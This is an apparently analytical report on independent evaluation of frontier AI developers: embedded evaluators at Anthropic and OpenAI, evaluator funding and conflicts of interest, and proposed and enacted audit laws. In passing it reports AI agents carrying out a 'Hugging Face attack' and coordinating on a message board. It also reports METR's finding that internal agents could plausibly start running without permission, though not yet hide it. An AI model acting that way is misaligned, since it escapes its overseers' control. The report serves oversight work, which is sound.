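| Duration | Not reported | Four months | Six weeks | Not reported | Not reported |
| Access | Close to that of risk assessment staff, with a few exclusions | Code, data, checkpoints and monitoring for agreed claims and models | A handful of models; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Checkpoints, attempts and monitoring records from one training run | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
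| Contact with employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff whom OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others | Researchers whom OpenAI approves, according to Mother Jones | Not reported | Works with OpenAI's researchers |
| Developer approves evaluator's staff | Not reported | Not reported | Yes | Not reported | Not reported |
| Payment | None, under METR's policy | Not reported | None; OpenAI covers computing | None, under METR's policy | Not reported |
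| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence | Non-public information; no results on internal-only models | Not reported | Not reported |
| Appeals | METR can object publicly | Apollo can explain the effect publicly | OpenAI executives, then the board's safety committee | Not reported | Not reported |

### Does OpenAI's programme keep Altman's promise?

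Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. She said interviews matter because employees point out what an evaluator has missed. She also objected that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. In her view, someone who can speak only to approved colleagues and has no access to Slack is hardly an employee.

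OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they mattered most for the safety claims in question.

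The argument that standards are missing is only partly convincing. Transluce plans to report its working conditions against AEF-1, a standard the AI Evaluator Forum has already published, and METR set out detailed proposals for embedded work in October. OpenAI also didn't need an industry standard to know roughly what Altman meant by "employee-like". Ahmad's answer is better, since an evaluator with a precise question can learn more from the right training records than from general access. But it assumes that OpenAI and the evaluator already know which records matter, and Von Arx argues that they may not.

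Access to Slack and open interviews would matter most for judging management. As OpenAI describes them, the four assessments cover models, tests, monitors and training, but not how the company decides to release a model or respond to an alarm. Before the Hugging Face attack, an evaluator who saw every transcript but no messages between staff could have found the agents' message board and still not known why staff let the evaluation continue. Anthropic's agreement covers the company's practices as well as its models, so METR should be able to investigate such a decision at Anthropic.

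Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with choosing four good partners when nobody was forcing it to, but he thinks the programme does not fulfil Altman's pledge. He notes that OpenAI cited the White House Accord but not the pledge, and takes this as a sign that the company is retreating to a weaker commitment. He hopes the pilots will lead to something stronger. He reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

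Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, had worried that the company would pull back from METR. The November agreement is evidence against the worst version of that fear, because OpenAI now plans two more assessments with METR. Korbak was also concerned that his former colleagues had become afraid to speak. That concern remains, and the rule that Apollo must tell OpenAI when an unapproved employee approaches it is unlikely to reassure them.

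Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, goes further and says the arrangement is not truly independent, because OpenAI has the final say on much of the investigation and gives each assessor different terms. The objection to OpenAI's final say is fair, but it also applies to a lesser degree to Anthropic, which chose METR and decided what each tier may see. Different terms can suit different questions, but they make results harder to compare, and a developer could use them to give its most demanding evaluator the least access. METR asked OpenAI for more than it got, but there is no evidence that OpenAI set the terms to restrict a demanding evaluator.

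OpenAI can argue for tighter restrictions than Anthropic's because it is letting in four organisations at once, and each additional person who can read everything raises the risk that secrets reach a rival. But METR works with both companies, and Anthropic handled that risk by putting an information barrier around METR's team and withholding a few kinds of material. OpenAI could try the same approach with one of its four evaluators before extending it to the others.

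OpenAI's terms have improved since the summer. METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose OpenAI's redactions in their July pilot, but Apollo and Transluce can now explain how redactions affected their conclusions. Judging by the published terms, though, only Anthropic has come close to giving evaluators employee-like access.

### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, and it is the best example so far of what outsiders can learn from months of access to a developer's data. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish that the project is separate from the work of the six embedded evaluators and began well before they arrived.

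AI that speeds up AI research could produce dangerous abilities before anyone has prepared for them. METR received data on training methods and computing power, test scores for unreleased models, forecasts for future models, and Anthropic's own analyses. It also interviewed the staff responsible.

METR's main measure was an index that Anthropic uses to combine many test scores into one. The Indian Express reports that the index has risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also considered other evidence and judged that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

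METR then tried to work out what caused the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't responsible. It estimated that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) stresses how uncertain METR considers that number. On the simplest reading, if progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI's help Anthropic would still be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR was told that AI mostly assists human researchers and makes few fully autonomous contributions, but METR saw signs that this could soon change.

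Employees gave much larger numbers in informal Slack polls, where those using the most capable internal model said on average that it made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a speedup for one person is not the same as a speedup for the company. A researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait just as long for an experiment to finish. Access to Slack can give evaluators extra evidence, but they have to be careful with what staff say there.

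METR found no major bottleneck likely to stop further progress over the next 12 months. It wasn't confident in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more details. A team that stayed only two weeks might have published one of the earlier, mistaken views.

The estimate also has weaknesses that access can't fix. The index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look faster by comparison. On the other hand, METR may have underestimated the speedup from further automation.

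Access to unreleased models made a clear difference. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace of progress had not changed, apart from one jump. That argument is much harder to sustain when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. METR could not have published this result under the rule that Transluce accepted at OpenAI.

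METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This supports the critics' claim that outsiders need to check what companies tell the public. Anthropic's later estimates were closer to METR's. Anthropic estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times in the document for its model Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer models.

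### What Anthropic removed

For this project, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, a much broader right than the one in its October agreement with the embedded team. In its report, which uncutnews.ch published in German as *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR warned that Anthropic had removed much of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely and included a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But it conceded that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

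The missing evidence was also hard to interpret. METR says much of it could plausibly be read in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. An outside expert who saw it might reach a different conclusion from METR's, and readers can't tell how different.

McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them because the details were, he said, commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. This is a better argument than secrecy for its own sake, but the commercial and safety reasons would justify the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell which mattered more. Anthropic could let a second evaluator or a government institute check METR's judgement by sharing the evidence under the same confidentiality rules, without revealing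 the details to competitors.

The report is also an imperfect test of whether Anthropic would allow an embarrassing finding to be published. The finding that its models were improving twice as fast was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for a slower pace. But the company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and some investors would welcome the news. A finding that Anthropic had ignored a serious warning would be a harder test, because hardly anybody would welcome it.

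McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report on where Anthropic stands under its Responsible Scaling Policy. METR's Ajeya Cotra, describing her colleagues' work, had already said the company appeared to have crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic's response to that claim will show whether an outside finding can change the company's decisions as well as public opinion.

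### Results still to come

None of the five agreements in the table had produced a published assessment by late November. METR's list of posts up to 23 November includes its 20 October and 5 November reviews of Anthropic's August risk report, but nothing from the embedded team and no report on Anthropic's four hacking incidents, which METR is investigating separately. SecureBio's review of the chemical and biological chapter was still under way when Anthropic announced its tiers.

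At OpenAI, Transluce can't finish its six weeks before mid-January 2027. Apollo plans two reports, one on training incentives and one on evaluations, internal use and detection, but it gave no start date when it announced the pilot. METR and Goodfire haven't published findings from their new agreements either.

Google, Meta and xAI also signed the White House Accord, but there is no sign yet of comparable embedded evaluators at any of them, though Google DeepMind and Meta have worked with METR on pilot risk assessments.

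## Financial disclosures: how independent are the outside evaluators?

Anthropic and OpenAI chose which evaluators to give access to, and experts worry this makes the evaluators less independent, according to Reuters. Critics also question the evaluators' funding. METR and Transluce take no money from the developers they are examining, but some of the donors behind AI safety work own shares in a developer or work for one.

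### What METR accepts and refuses

METR refuses money from AI companies and their employees, including both executives and junior staff. Its donors include the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, The Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It also receives some public money from Britain's AI Security Institute and from a small contract with the European AI Office.

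METR's funding has grown quickly. In October 2024, The Audacious Project, a funding initiative, raised about $38 million for Canary, a joint project of METR and the research organisation RAND. About $17 million of this was for METR, according to its *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR told donors that each of its three main lines of work could make good use of about $5 million in 2026, a total of $15 million. In August 2026, it announced $71 million in commitments, nearly five times the $15 million.

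A heading in Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* presents the $71 million as $142 million a year. This is misleading because donors often spread a commitment over several years, and METR may not have another half-year like it. Still, if each of METR's roughly 35 employees cost $700,000 a year, the new commitments alone would pay for nearly three years of work, so METR could lose a donor or a developer's goodwill without closing soon afterwards.

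METR could now pay for the $400,000 worth of free tokens it used to investigate the Hugging Face attack, but it still depends on developers for things that donations can't buy, such as access to unreleased models.

### Transluce, Redwood and the paid evaluators

Transluce accepts gifts that METR would refuse. Under its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated on 3 November 2026, it reports each year what share of its revenue came from AI developers and their employees. In 2025, 32% came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. The companies themselves gave nothing. Transluce may also sell evaluations to developers if it discloses the payment, but it had not sold any by November 2026.

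An employee's gift is different from a company's, since the employee may want a tough evaluator and can't use an unrestricted donation to dictate the work. But few organisations could easily lose 38% of their revenue, and many of these donors probably gain when their employers' share prices rise.

Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, gave Transluce more than five times as much as OpenAI's own staff did. If this influenced Transluce at all in the pilot at OpenAI, it might make Transluce harsher on the company. Transluce promises to disclose, with each set of results, any funding from the developer, its immediate competitors or the employees of either.

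Transluce counts donors as developer employees only if they worked for a developer when they gave. Someone who left Anthropic on Friday and donated on Monday would not count, even if they still held all their shares. As more wealthy employees leave, the published percentage could fall while Transluce's reliance on donations funded by developer shares rises.

Redwood Research gets its support from a foundation. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave it $36 million. This funding makes it easier to believe Buck's claim that Redwood could survive without its official relationships with developers. It also makes Coefficient's opinion very important to Redwood.

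*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, but said when announcing the deal that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) includes a rule against financial dependence that still allows the company to pay evaluators. Losing one client would hurt a large consultancy less than a small nonprofit, though the consultancy may also hope to sell that client other services.

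Smaller organisations also work for AI companies. The *Support us* page of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists model evaluations for xAI in 2025 and a small pilot of a new benchmark for Anthropic in 2024. Readers comparing the scores of different companies' models can check there whether Epoch AI has worked for any of those companies.

### Dependence at one remove

An evaluator can depend on a developer without receiving anything from it. If a foundation owns shares in Anthropic and funds a group that examines Anthropic, the foundation has more to give when the company does well.

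In the best-documented example, Forbes reported that Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved a stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. By that November, Forbes estimated the stake's value at $500 million. According to Protos, Forbes later put the donated stake at up to 0.8% of Anthropic. A 0.8% stake would be worth about $7.7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. Moskovitz says the shares are entirely in the couple's foundation and bring them no personal benefit.

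Bass (2026), a writer who posted on X what he called an audit of Anthropic's finances, identifies that foundation as Good Ventures. He claims that the Anthropic shares make up most of its portfolio, but the public figures don't establish this. Good Ventures' latest tax filing shows $10.1 billion in assets and groups private investments together without naming Anthropic. Valued at $7.7 billion, the stake would be about 43% of the portfolio if the $10.1 billion excludes it, or about 45% if the $10.1 billion includes it at the earlier $500 million value. Either share would be very large for a holding in one company, though changes in the foundation's other assets could raise or lower it, and the $7.7 billion assumes a 0.8% stake, the top of Forbes's range.

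Good Ventures is the founding partner of Coefficient Giving, though the two are legally separate. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, has written that the Anthropic shares did not go to Coefficient. The correction is fair, but the connection remains if Good Ventures pays for grants that Coefficient recommends.

How strongly such a connection would tempt an evaluator to be lenient depends partly on how much a damaging report would lower Anthropic's value. Suppose the report lowers it by 1%, so that a $7.7 billion stake loses $77 million. If the foundation spends 5% of its assets each year, it has about $3.9 million less to give each year. An evaluator that receives 2% of its grants would lose about $77,000 a year. If the report halved Anthropic's value, the loss would be about $3.9 million a year.

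The temptation is therefore small unless a report could do the company enormous damage. The evaluator has more to fear from a funder that dislikes a report and could refuse to renew the whole grant, whether or not it owns shares. By this reasoning, an evaluator with one dominant donor is in a weaker position than one with twenty donors who each own a little AI stock.

Grants from corporate foundations are closer to direct payment. Transluce treats the OpenAI Foundation as an AI developer because largely the same people govern the foundation and the company. A grant from the foundation would therefore count as developer funding in Transluce's annual disclosure. Other evaluators could sensibly copy this rule, since otherwise a developer could avoid being counted as a funder by paying them through its foundation.

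### Waiting for the stock market listings

Much more of this money may arrive when Anthropic and OpenAI go public. If both do, Berger expects new AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, which he compares to four or five Gates Foundations. Stan notes that this is a projection, not a commitment. The figure also covers every cause, so if 1% went to AI safety, that would be about $400 million a year.

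Neither listing had taken place by early September. In August, Newcomer's *Two Huge Exits Show the Power of a16z’s Megafund Model* reported that both companies still faced obstacles, and Anthropic was still preparing its share sale in November.

An AI company's stock market listing would reduce evaluators' independence by greatly increasing the amount of safety money that comes from AI shares, but it would also make the shares easier to sell. A donor who sells them and puts the money into a broad fund no longer gains when one developer gets a favourable report. Evaluators' indirect dependence on AI companies, through their donors, may therefore be strongest now, while many donors hold shares in private companies that they can't easily sell.

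### The case against METR

SE Gyges made the fullest argument against METR's independence in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), published four days after Amodei proposed embedded evaluators. Gyges says flatly that it is not, and begins with METR's own disclosure: some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts staff from some of those companies.

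Gyges compares METR's staff with accountants, who would normally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. The accountants' managers shouldn't have that kind of history with the client's managers either. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if the same rules applied to it. In its disclosure, METR doesn't say how many people have such ties or whether any of them assess Anthropic, so an outsider can't tell whether Gyges is right. But rules that cover only money do have a weakness, because someone may find it harder to criticise a close friend's work than a company whose shares a donor owns.

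People have also moved between these organisations. METR began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, whose head, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI. Several prominent METR employees used to work at Coefficient, according to Gyges. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that METR's staff also includes former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It names David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, among METR's critics.

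Bass, whose post drew nearly five million views, makes a more sweeping accusation and wants Congress to investigate. Protos reported his claims without checking them. The table separates the documented financial and family ties from the two critics' conclusions. The RAND grant record comes from *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*, a page on Longterm Wiki, which republishes grant data.

| Documented | What critics infer |
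|---|---|
| Coefficient, under its old name, gave RAND $10 million over three years for Canary, the project RAND shares with METR | RAND was probably meant to pass the money to METR (Gyges, who admits being unable to prove it) |
| Holden Karnofsky, Coefficient's former chief executive, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient funded the centre where METR began | METR was never meaningfully independent of Anthropic (Gyges) |
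| Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation holds Anthropic shares | METR can't afford to harm Anthropic's growth and is on its "payroll" (Bass) |
| Coefficient had supplied most of the funding of the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism as of 2025. Tarbell says donors don't control its reporting | The same donors pay for frightening stories about AI and then for METR to solve the problem (Bass) |

The inference about RAND is plausible but weak, because RAND had its own work to do on Canary and the record lists RAND as the recipient. METR could settle the question by publishing how much it received through RAND and who originally supplied the money.

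Bass's payroll claim conflicts with METR's rule against company money, and METR's list of main donors includes neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures. The list does include pooled funds, such as Longview Philanthropy's, without naming the people who gave to them. METR's rule bars gifts made by company employees or at their direction, but as worded, it would not clearly stop an Anthropic employee from giving to a pooled fund whose managers then chose to fund METR.

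His wider theory is also nearly impossible to test, because both a reassuring report and a frightening one would fit it. He argues that METR can't be trusted to judge Anthropic because METR needs the company to grow, but also that alarming claims about AI create hype that helps Anthropic.

METR's published work counts against the simplest version of the charge, that companies have captured their evaluators. In November it concluded that Anthropic's public risk report had understated how much AI development was speeding up. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and found that their internal agents plausibly had the means and motive to start running somewhere without permission. A captured evaluator would have little reason to publish this, although the report also found, more reassuringly for the companies, that agents could not yet hide such an operation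 from an active search.

Readers can't tell from these reports what METR left out. Its investigators admitted that fear of discouraging future invitations affected some judgements in their Hugging Face report, and nobody has produced comparable evidence that a donor influenced METR's findings. On present evidence, the need for access threatens METR's independence more than its funding does.

Gyges also argues that METR is too small, joking that it doesn't have enough relevant staff for a poker game. That exaggerates, since METR had six people at Anthropic a month later. But METR's website lists about 25 technical staff, so a single developer was already taking up the equivalent of about a quarter of them.

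In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. It called its tests of GPT-4 and an early Claude model informal pilots. The statement helps defend METR against the charge of misleading the public, but it also supports Gyges's objection to Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors. METR can now publish without Anthropic's approval, but it still has no government authority.

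### Which remedies would help?

Disclosure takes little effort and lets readers judge for themselves, but it doesn't remove bias. Most published drug trials name their funder, yet company-funded trials still reach more favourable conclusions than other trials.

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations of AI. As Transluce describes it, requirement 2.3 obliges evaluators to publish and implement a conflict-of-interest policy, but it doesn't limit how much company-linked money they may take. METR, which refuses gifts from AI company employees, and Transluce, which got 38% of its revenue from such gifts, could both comply. A developer that cites AEF-1 therefore shows that readers can look up its evaluator's conflict-of-interest rules, but not that the evaluator takes no company-linked money.

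A firewall can keep the people who write a report from knowing which donors or developers their managers are trying to please. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, ranging from public information to information that only a small internal group can see, and applies them to funding and relationships with developers as well as technical secrets. METR designed the system mainly to prevent leaks, but it could also protect researchers from pressure to please donors or developers. It would give less protection to METR's leaders, who deal with donors and developers and are also responsible for what METR publishes.

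Bans on holding shares deal with the most obvious personal conflicts. Anthropic's evaluators can't own equity in it. As an organisation, Transluce holds no shares in developers, and at a minimum it bars people from evaluating a developer in which they, their spouse or a dependant have a significant financial interest. These rules don't cover evaluators' donors, and extending the ban to them would exclude some of the field's largest supporters. Under a milder rule, evaluators could limit the share of their budget that comes from any one donor, or ask donors to sell their AI shares before making a large gift.

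None of these rules covers friendships. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its staff for conflicts of interest and publish the result. METR could do this without any developer's permission. The accountants would need to adapt their usual standards to a field where many experts know one another. But even a count of how many METR staff have close friends or former partners at each developer would be more informative than METR's general disclosure.

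A cooling-off period would stop people from evaluating a former employer too soon, or from joining a company they have just evaluated. Transluce's minimum rule covers people who currently work for a developer, so someone who left OpenAI last month and sold their shares could still assess it. A one-year wait would reduce the conflict of interest but make it even harder to find qualified evaluators.

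### Hiring when developers pay more

METR competes with developers for staff because it needs people who know frontier research well enough to check developers' safety arguments. Its founder explained in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that these arguments increasingly depend on details of how developers train their models.

Independent experts in other fields are joining AI companies too. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* reports that the economists Chad Jones, Anton Korinek and Alex Imas recently gave up academic jobs to join the Anthropic Institute and Google DeepMind. Jones estimated how much society should spend on reducing AI risk. American professors of philosophy, political science and economics have median salaries of $80,000 to $124,000, while an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. The article suggests that access probably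 attracts them even more than pay. It compares the trend to the revolving door between regulators and industry, in which officials may be gentler with a company that could later employ them.

Transformer is also linked to the same few donors through its publisher, the Tarbell Center. Its *Editorial standards and ethics* states that it keeps editorial independence and discloses its funders when it reports on them. The link doesn't discredit Transformer's reporting on pay, which anyone can check, but it shows how hard it is to find people who follow AI safety closely and have no connection to those donors.

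METR told donors that their support, along with strong interest from candidates, helped it recruit researchers from top doctoral programmes and an experienced chief operating officer between March and June 2026. Hiring new doctoral graduates increases the total number of evaluators, unlike hiring staff from other evaluation groups. Ryan Greenblatt, who investigated the Hugging Face attack for Redwood, now appears on METR's list of technical staff.

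METR could probably afford a cooling-off period for people who leave. Paying five departing evaluators $400,000 each to stay out of AI companies for a year would cost $2 million, less than 3% of its new commitments. It would be harder to persuade talented people to accept the restriction when they join, since a year is a long time away from such a fast-moving field.

### If AI companies lose value

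Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI increasingly depends on the value of AI companies. In the worst case, a serious accident would make investors sell AI shares, and evaluators would have more to investigate while their donors had less to give.

Transluce would lose 19% of its revenue if gifts from Anthropic and OpenAI employees fell by half and its funding was otherwise the same as in 2025. METR doesn't take such gifts, so it is less directly exposed, but a fall in technology shares could still affect its wealthy donors and the foundations that support it. Some of METR's $71 million may also be pledges that donors have yet to pay.

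A foundation that holds AI shares can protect an evaluator from a later crash by selling some of them now, while prices are high, and paying several years of grants in advance. Paying in advance also means the foundation gives up the power to cut off the money after a report it dislikes.

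## Compulsory audits: who chooses, licenses and pays the auditor

METR, Apollo and the other evaluators inside AI companies are there by invitation. A law can require a company to let an auditor in, but most of the measures written so far still let the company choose and pay the auditor.

### What a thorough audit would involve

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026 with 48 contributors, sets out what an audit should cover and how far readers should trust it. Auditors would look at four kinds of danger: misuse of a model, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. For each, they would check the company's claims, then compare its practice with its own policies, the law and good industry practice.

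The proposal covers whole companies because an accurate audit of one model can still give a misleading picture of the developer. An audit limited to products on sale would have missed the internal research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. An audit can also go out of date within days if the developer gives a model a new tool or loosens a filter. Under the proposal, findings would therefore lapse when the facts behind them change.

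*Frontier AI Auditing* defines four levels of assurance. The cost figures are loose estimates.

| Level | Length | What the auditor relies on | What it could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to the model, some internal documents, the company's word | Gaps between policy and practice; hidden training runs | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Internal records, interviews, repeats of some company tests | Problems outside the sample; deliberate concealment | $1 million or more |
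| 3, high | Several years | Full access to models, constant monitoring, authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception | Several million a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Several independent teams, unannounced inspections, tamper-evident logs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million a year |

A level describes how sure the auditor is of its findings. A high level doesn't mean the company is safe, because the auditor could be highly confident that the company's safeguards are terrible. The proposal recommends level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 soon for the leading companies. It treats levels 3 and 4 as not yet achievable.

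Auditors would see training records, decision logs and accounts of how the company used its computing power, and could interview staff. Sensitive material could stay on the company's premises, where only some of the audit team could see it. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can when a client withholds records.

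The independence rules get stricter at each level. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and people moving between auditors and developers in either direction would face a cooling-off period. Level 2 adds a requirement that auditors have several sources of revenue. Payment would have to come from someone other than the audited company only at level 3, although the proposal calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Leaving this requirement until level 3 is hard to defend, since Gujarat's client-paid auditors misreported even short, simple inspections.

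The proposal would also create a nonprofit, modelled on the board that oversees American accounting firms, to inspect the auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. Contributors to the proposal include staff from METR, Apollo and Transluce, which could all take on more work if audits became compulsory. That is a reason to check their estimates of cost and readiness against other people's.

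### Illinois: an annual audit against the company's own promises

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) is the first American law to require outside audits of AI developers. It passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The audit rule applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

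Each developer hires its own auditor and may pay for the work, but it can't tie payment to the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must give the auditor access to all necessary materials, and the auditor must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules, according to DLA Piper (2026). The developer must also publish a redacted report within 30 days and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology supplier to governments. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

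The auditor checks whether the developer followed its own published safety framework. This avoids an argument about which safety standards are right, but it rewards vague promises. If one company promises to monitor every agent that can reach the internet and another promises "appropriate" monitoring, the first could fail its audit over a lapse that the second could have and still pass. An auditor also can't hold a company to a promise it has withdrawn, such as Anthropic's pledge to pause.

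### The FRONTIER Act: licensed verifiers

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would require two kinds of audit. The first is an annual compliance audit much like Illinois's, with nearly the same rules on hiring, payment and financial interests. It would cover developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years.

The second would apply only to developers with revenue above $5 billion that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. They would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The verifier would judge whether the company's safeguards are good enough, including those for models the company uses only internally. At least every six months, it would send its full report to the government and the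 company at the same time, so the company couldn't soften the findings before officials saw them, though it could redact the public version.

The company would have 14 days to tell the verifier what it had done or planned to do about the recommendations, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge whether that was adequate. The section on verifiers penalises a company for failing to answer, but not directly for giving an inadequate answer. The Under Secretary could fill this gap, because the bill requires her or him to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory.

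A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days unless renewed, and disobeying an order could bring fines of up to $10 million a day. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, pointed out that an earlier federal draft relied entirely on private audits after training and gave no agency a veto.

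A verifier could lose its licence if it lost its independence, broke its own assessment plan or approved a developer whose models turned out not to be safe enough. In the last case, it could keep the licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This gives verifiers a good reason to report problems, but also a reason to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves. The bill would shield them from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes, which may persuade more organisations to apply but would leave loss of the licence as the main penalty for careless work.

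Safeguards count as "good enough" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a company can pass without doing safety work that is worth its cost. Suppose a model would bring $100 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $1,000 billion disaster, an expected loss of $10 billion. It would pass even if another $100 million of safety work would halve the risk and save $5 billion in expected losses. A stricter test would require the company to make every safety improvement worth its cost.

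The bill has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. It went to committee on 23 July 2026 and was still there in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Democrats take control of the House in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026), and bills that haven't passed by then lapse. The bill would override state audit requirements, and the summary from Trahan's office names Illinois's law as a target. Illinois has also prepared for federal rules that leave its law in place, with a process for accepting compliance with equivalent federal audit rules instead of the state's, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

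### California and the European Union

Two California bills focused more on regulating AI auditors than on requiring audits. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI systems, and withdraw the designation from bad ones. Certification was optional, but it would have given developers some protection in injury lawsuits, so a developer could have chosen a lenient certifier and gained that protection as well as good publicity. AB 1405 would have made AI auditors enrol with the state before doing audits required by state law, which would have identified them without changing who hires them. It would also have given the public a way to report misconduct.

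The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and reduce serious risks. Its code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, calls for independent evaluators as well as in-house tests. A developer can skip the independent evaluation in some cases, such as when it searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none. The developer chooses the evaluator, but the European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A developer that hired a lenient evaluator could therefore still face one it didn't choose. The Commission can require changes, restrict a model's sale in Europe and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

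### The White House Accord and the case for self-policing

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits each company to internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord appoints no common auditor and specifies no testing method. Trump called it "morally binding", but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no new legal duties.

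Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that Trump described the approach as "self-policing". The administration wants to protect the public without heavy regulation that might cause America to lose its lead in AI. A voluntary agreement also lets companies start at once and change their methods as they learn, while Illinois's audits won't begin until 2028. The Accord may have encouraged OpenAI's November agreements with evaluators.

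The argument about flexibility is weaker against Illinois's law and the federal FRONTIER Act, which leave most technical tests out of the statute and don't make a developer wait for an auditor's approval before releasing a model. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the federal bill partly because private verifiers could use the industry's expertise while the government sets licensing criteria. Self-policing also has no remedy for a company that hires an undemanding evaluator, keeps the report private and tells its board that all is well, because that company would still be complying with the Accord.

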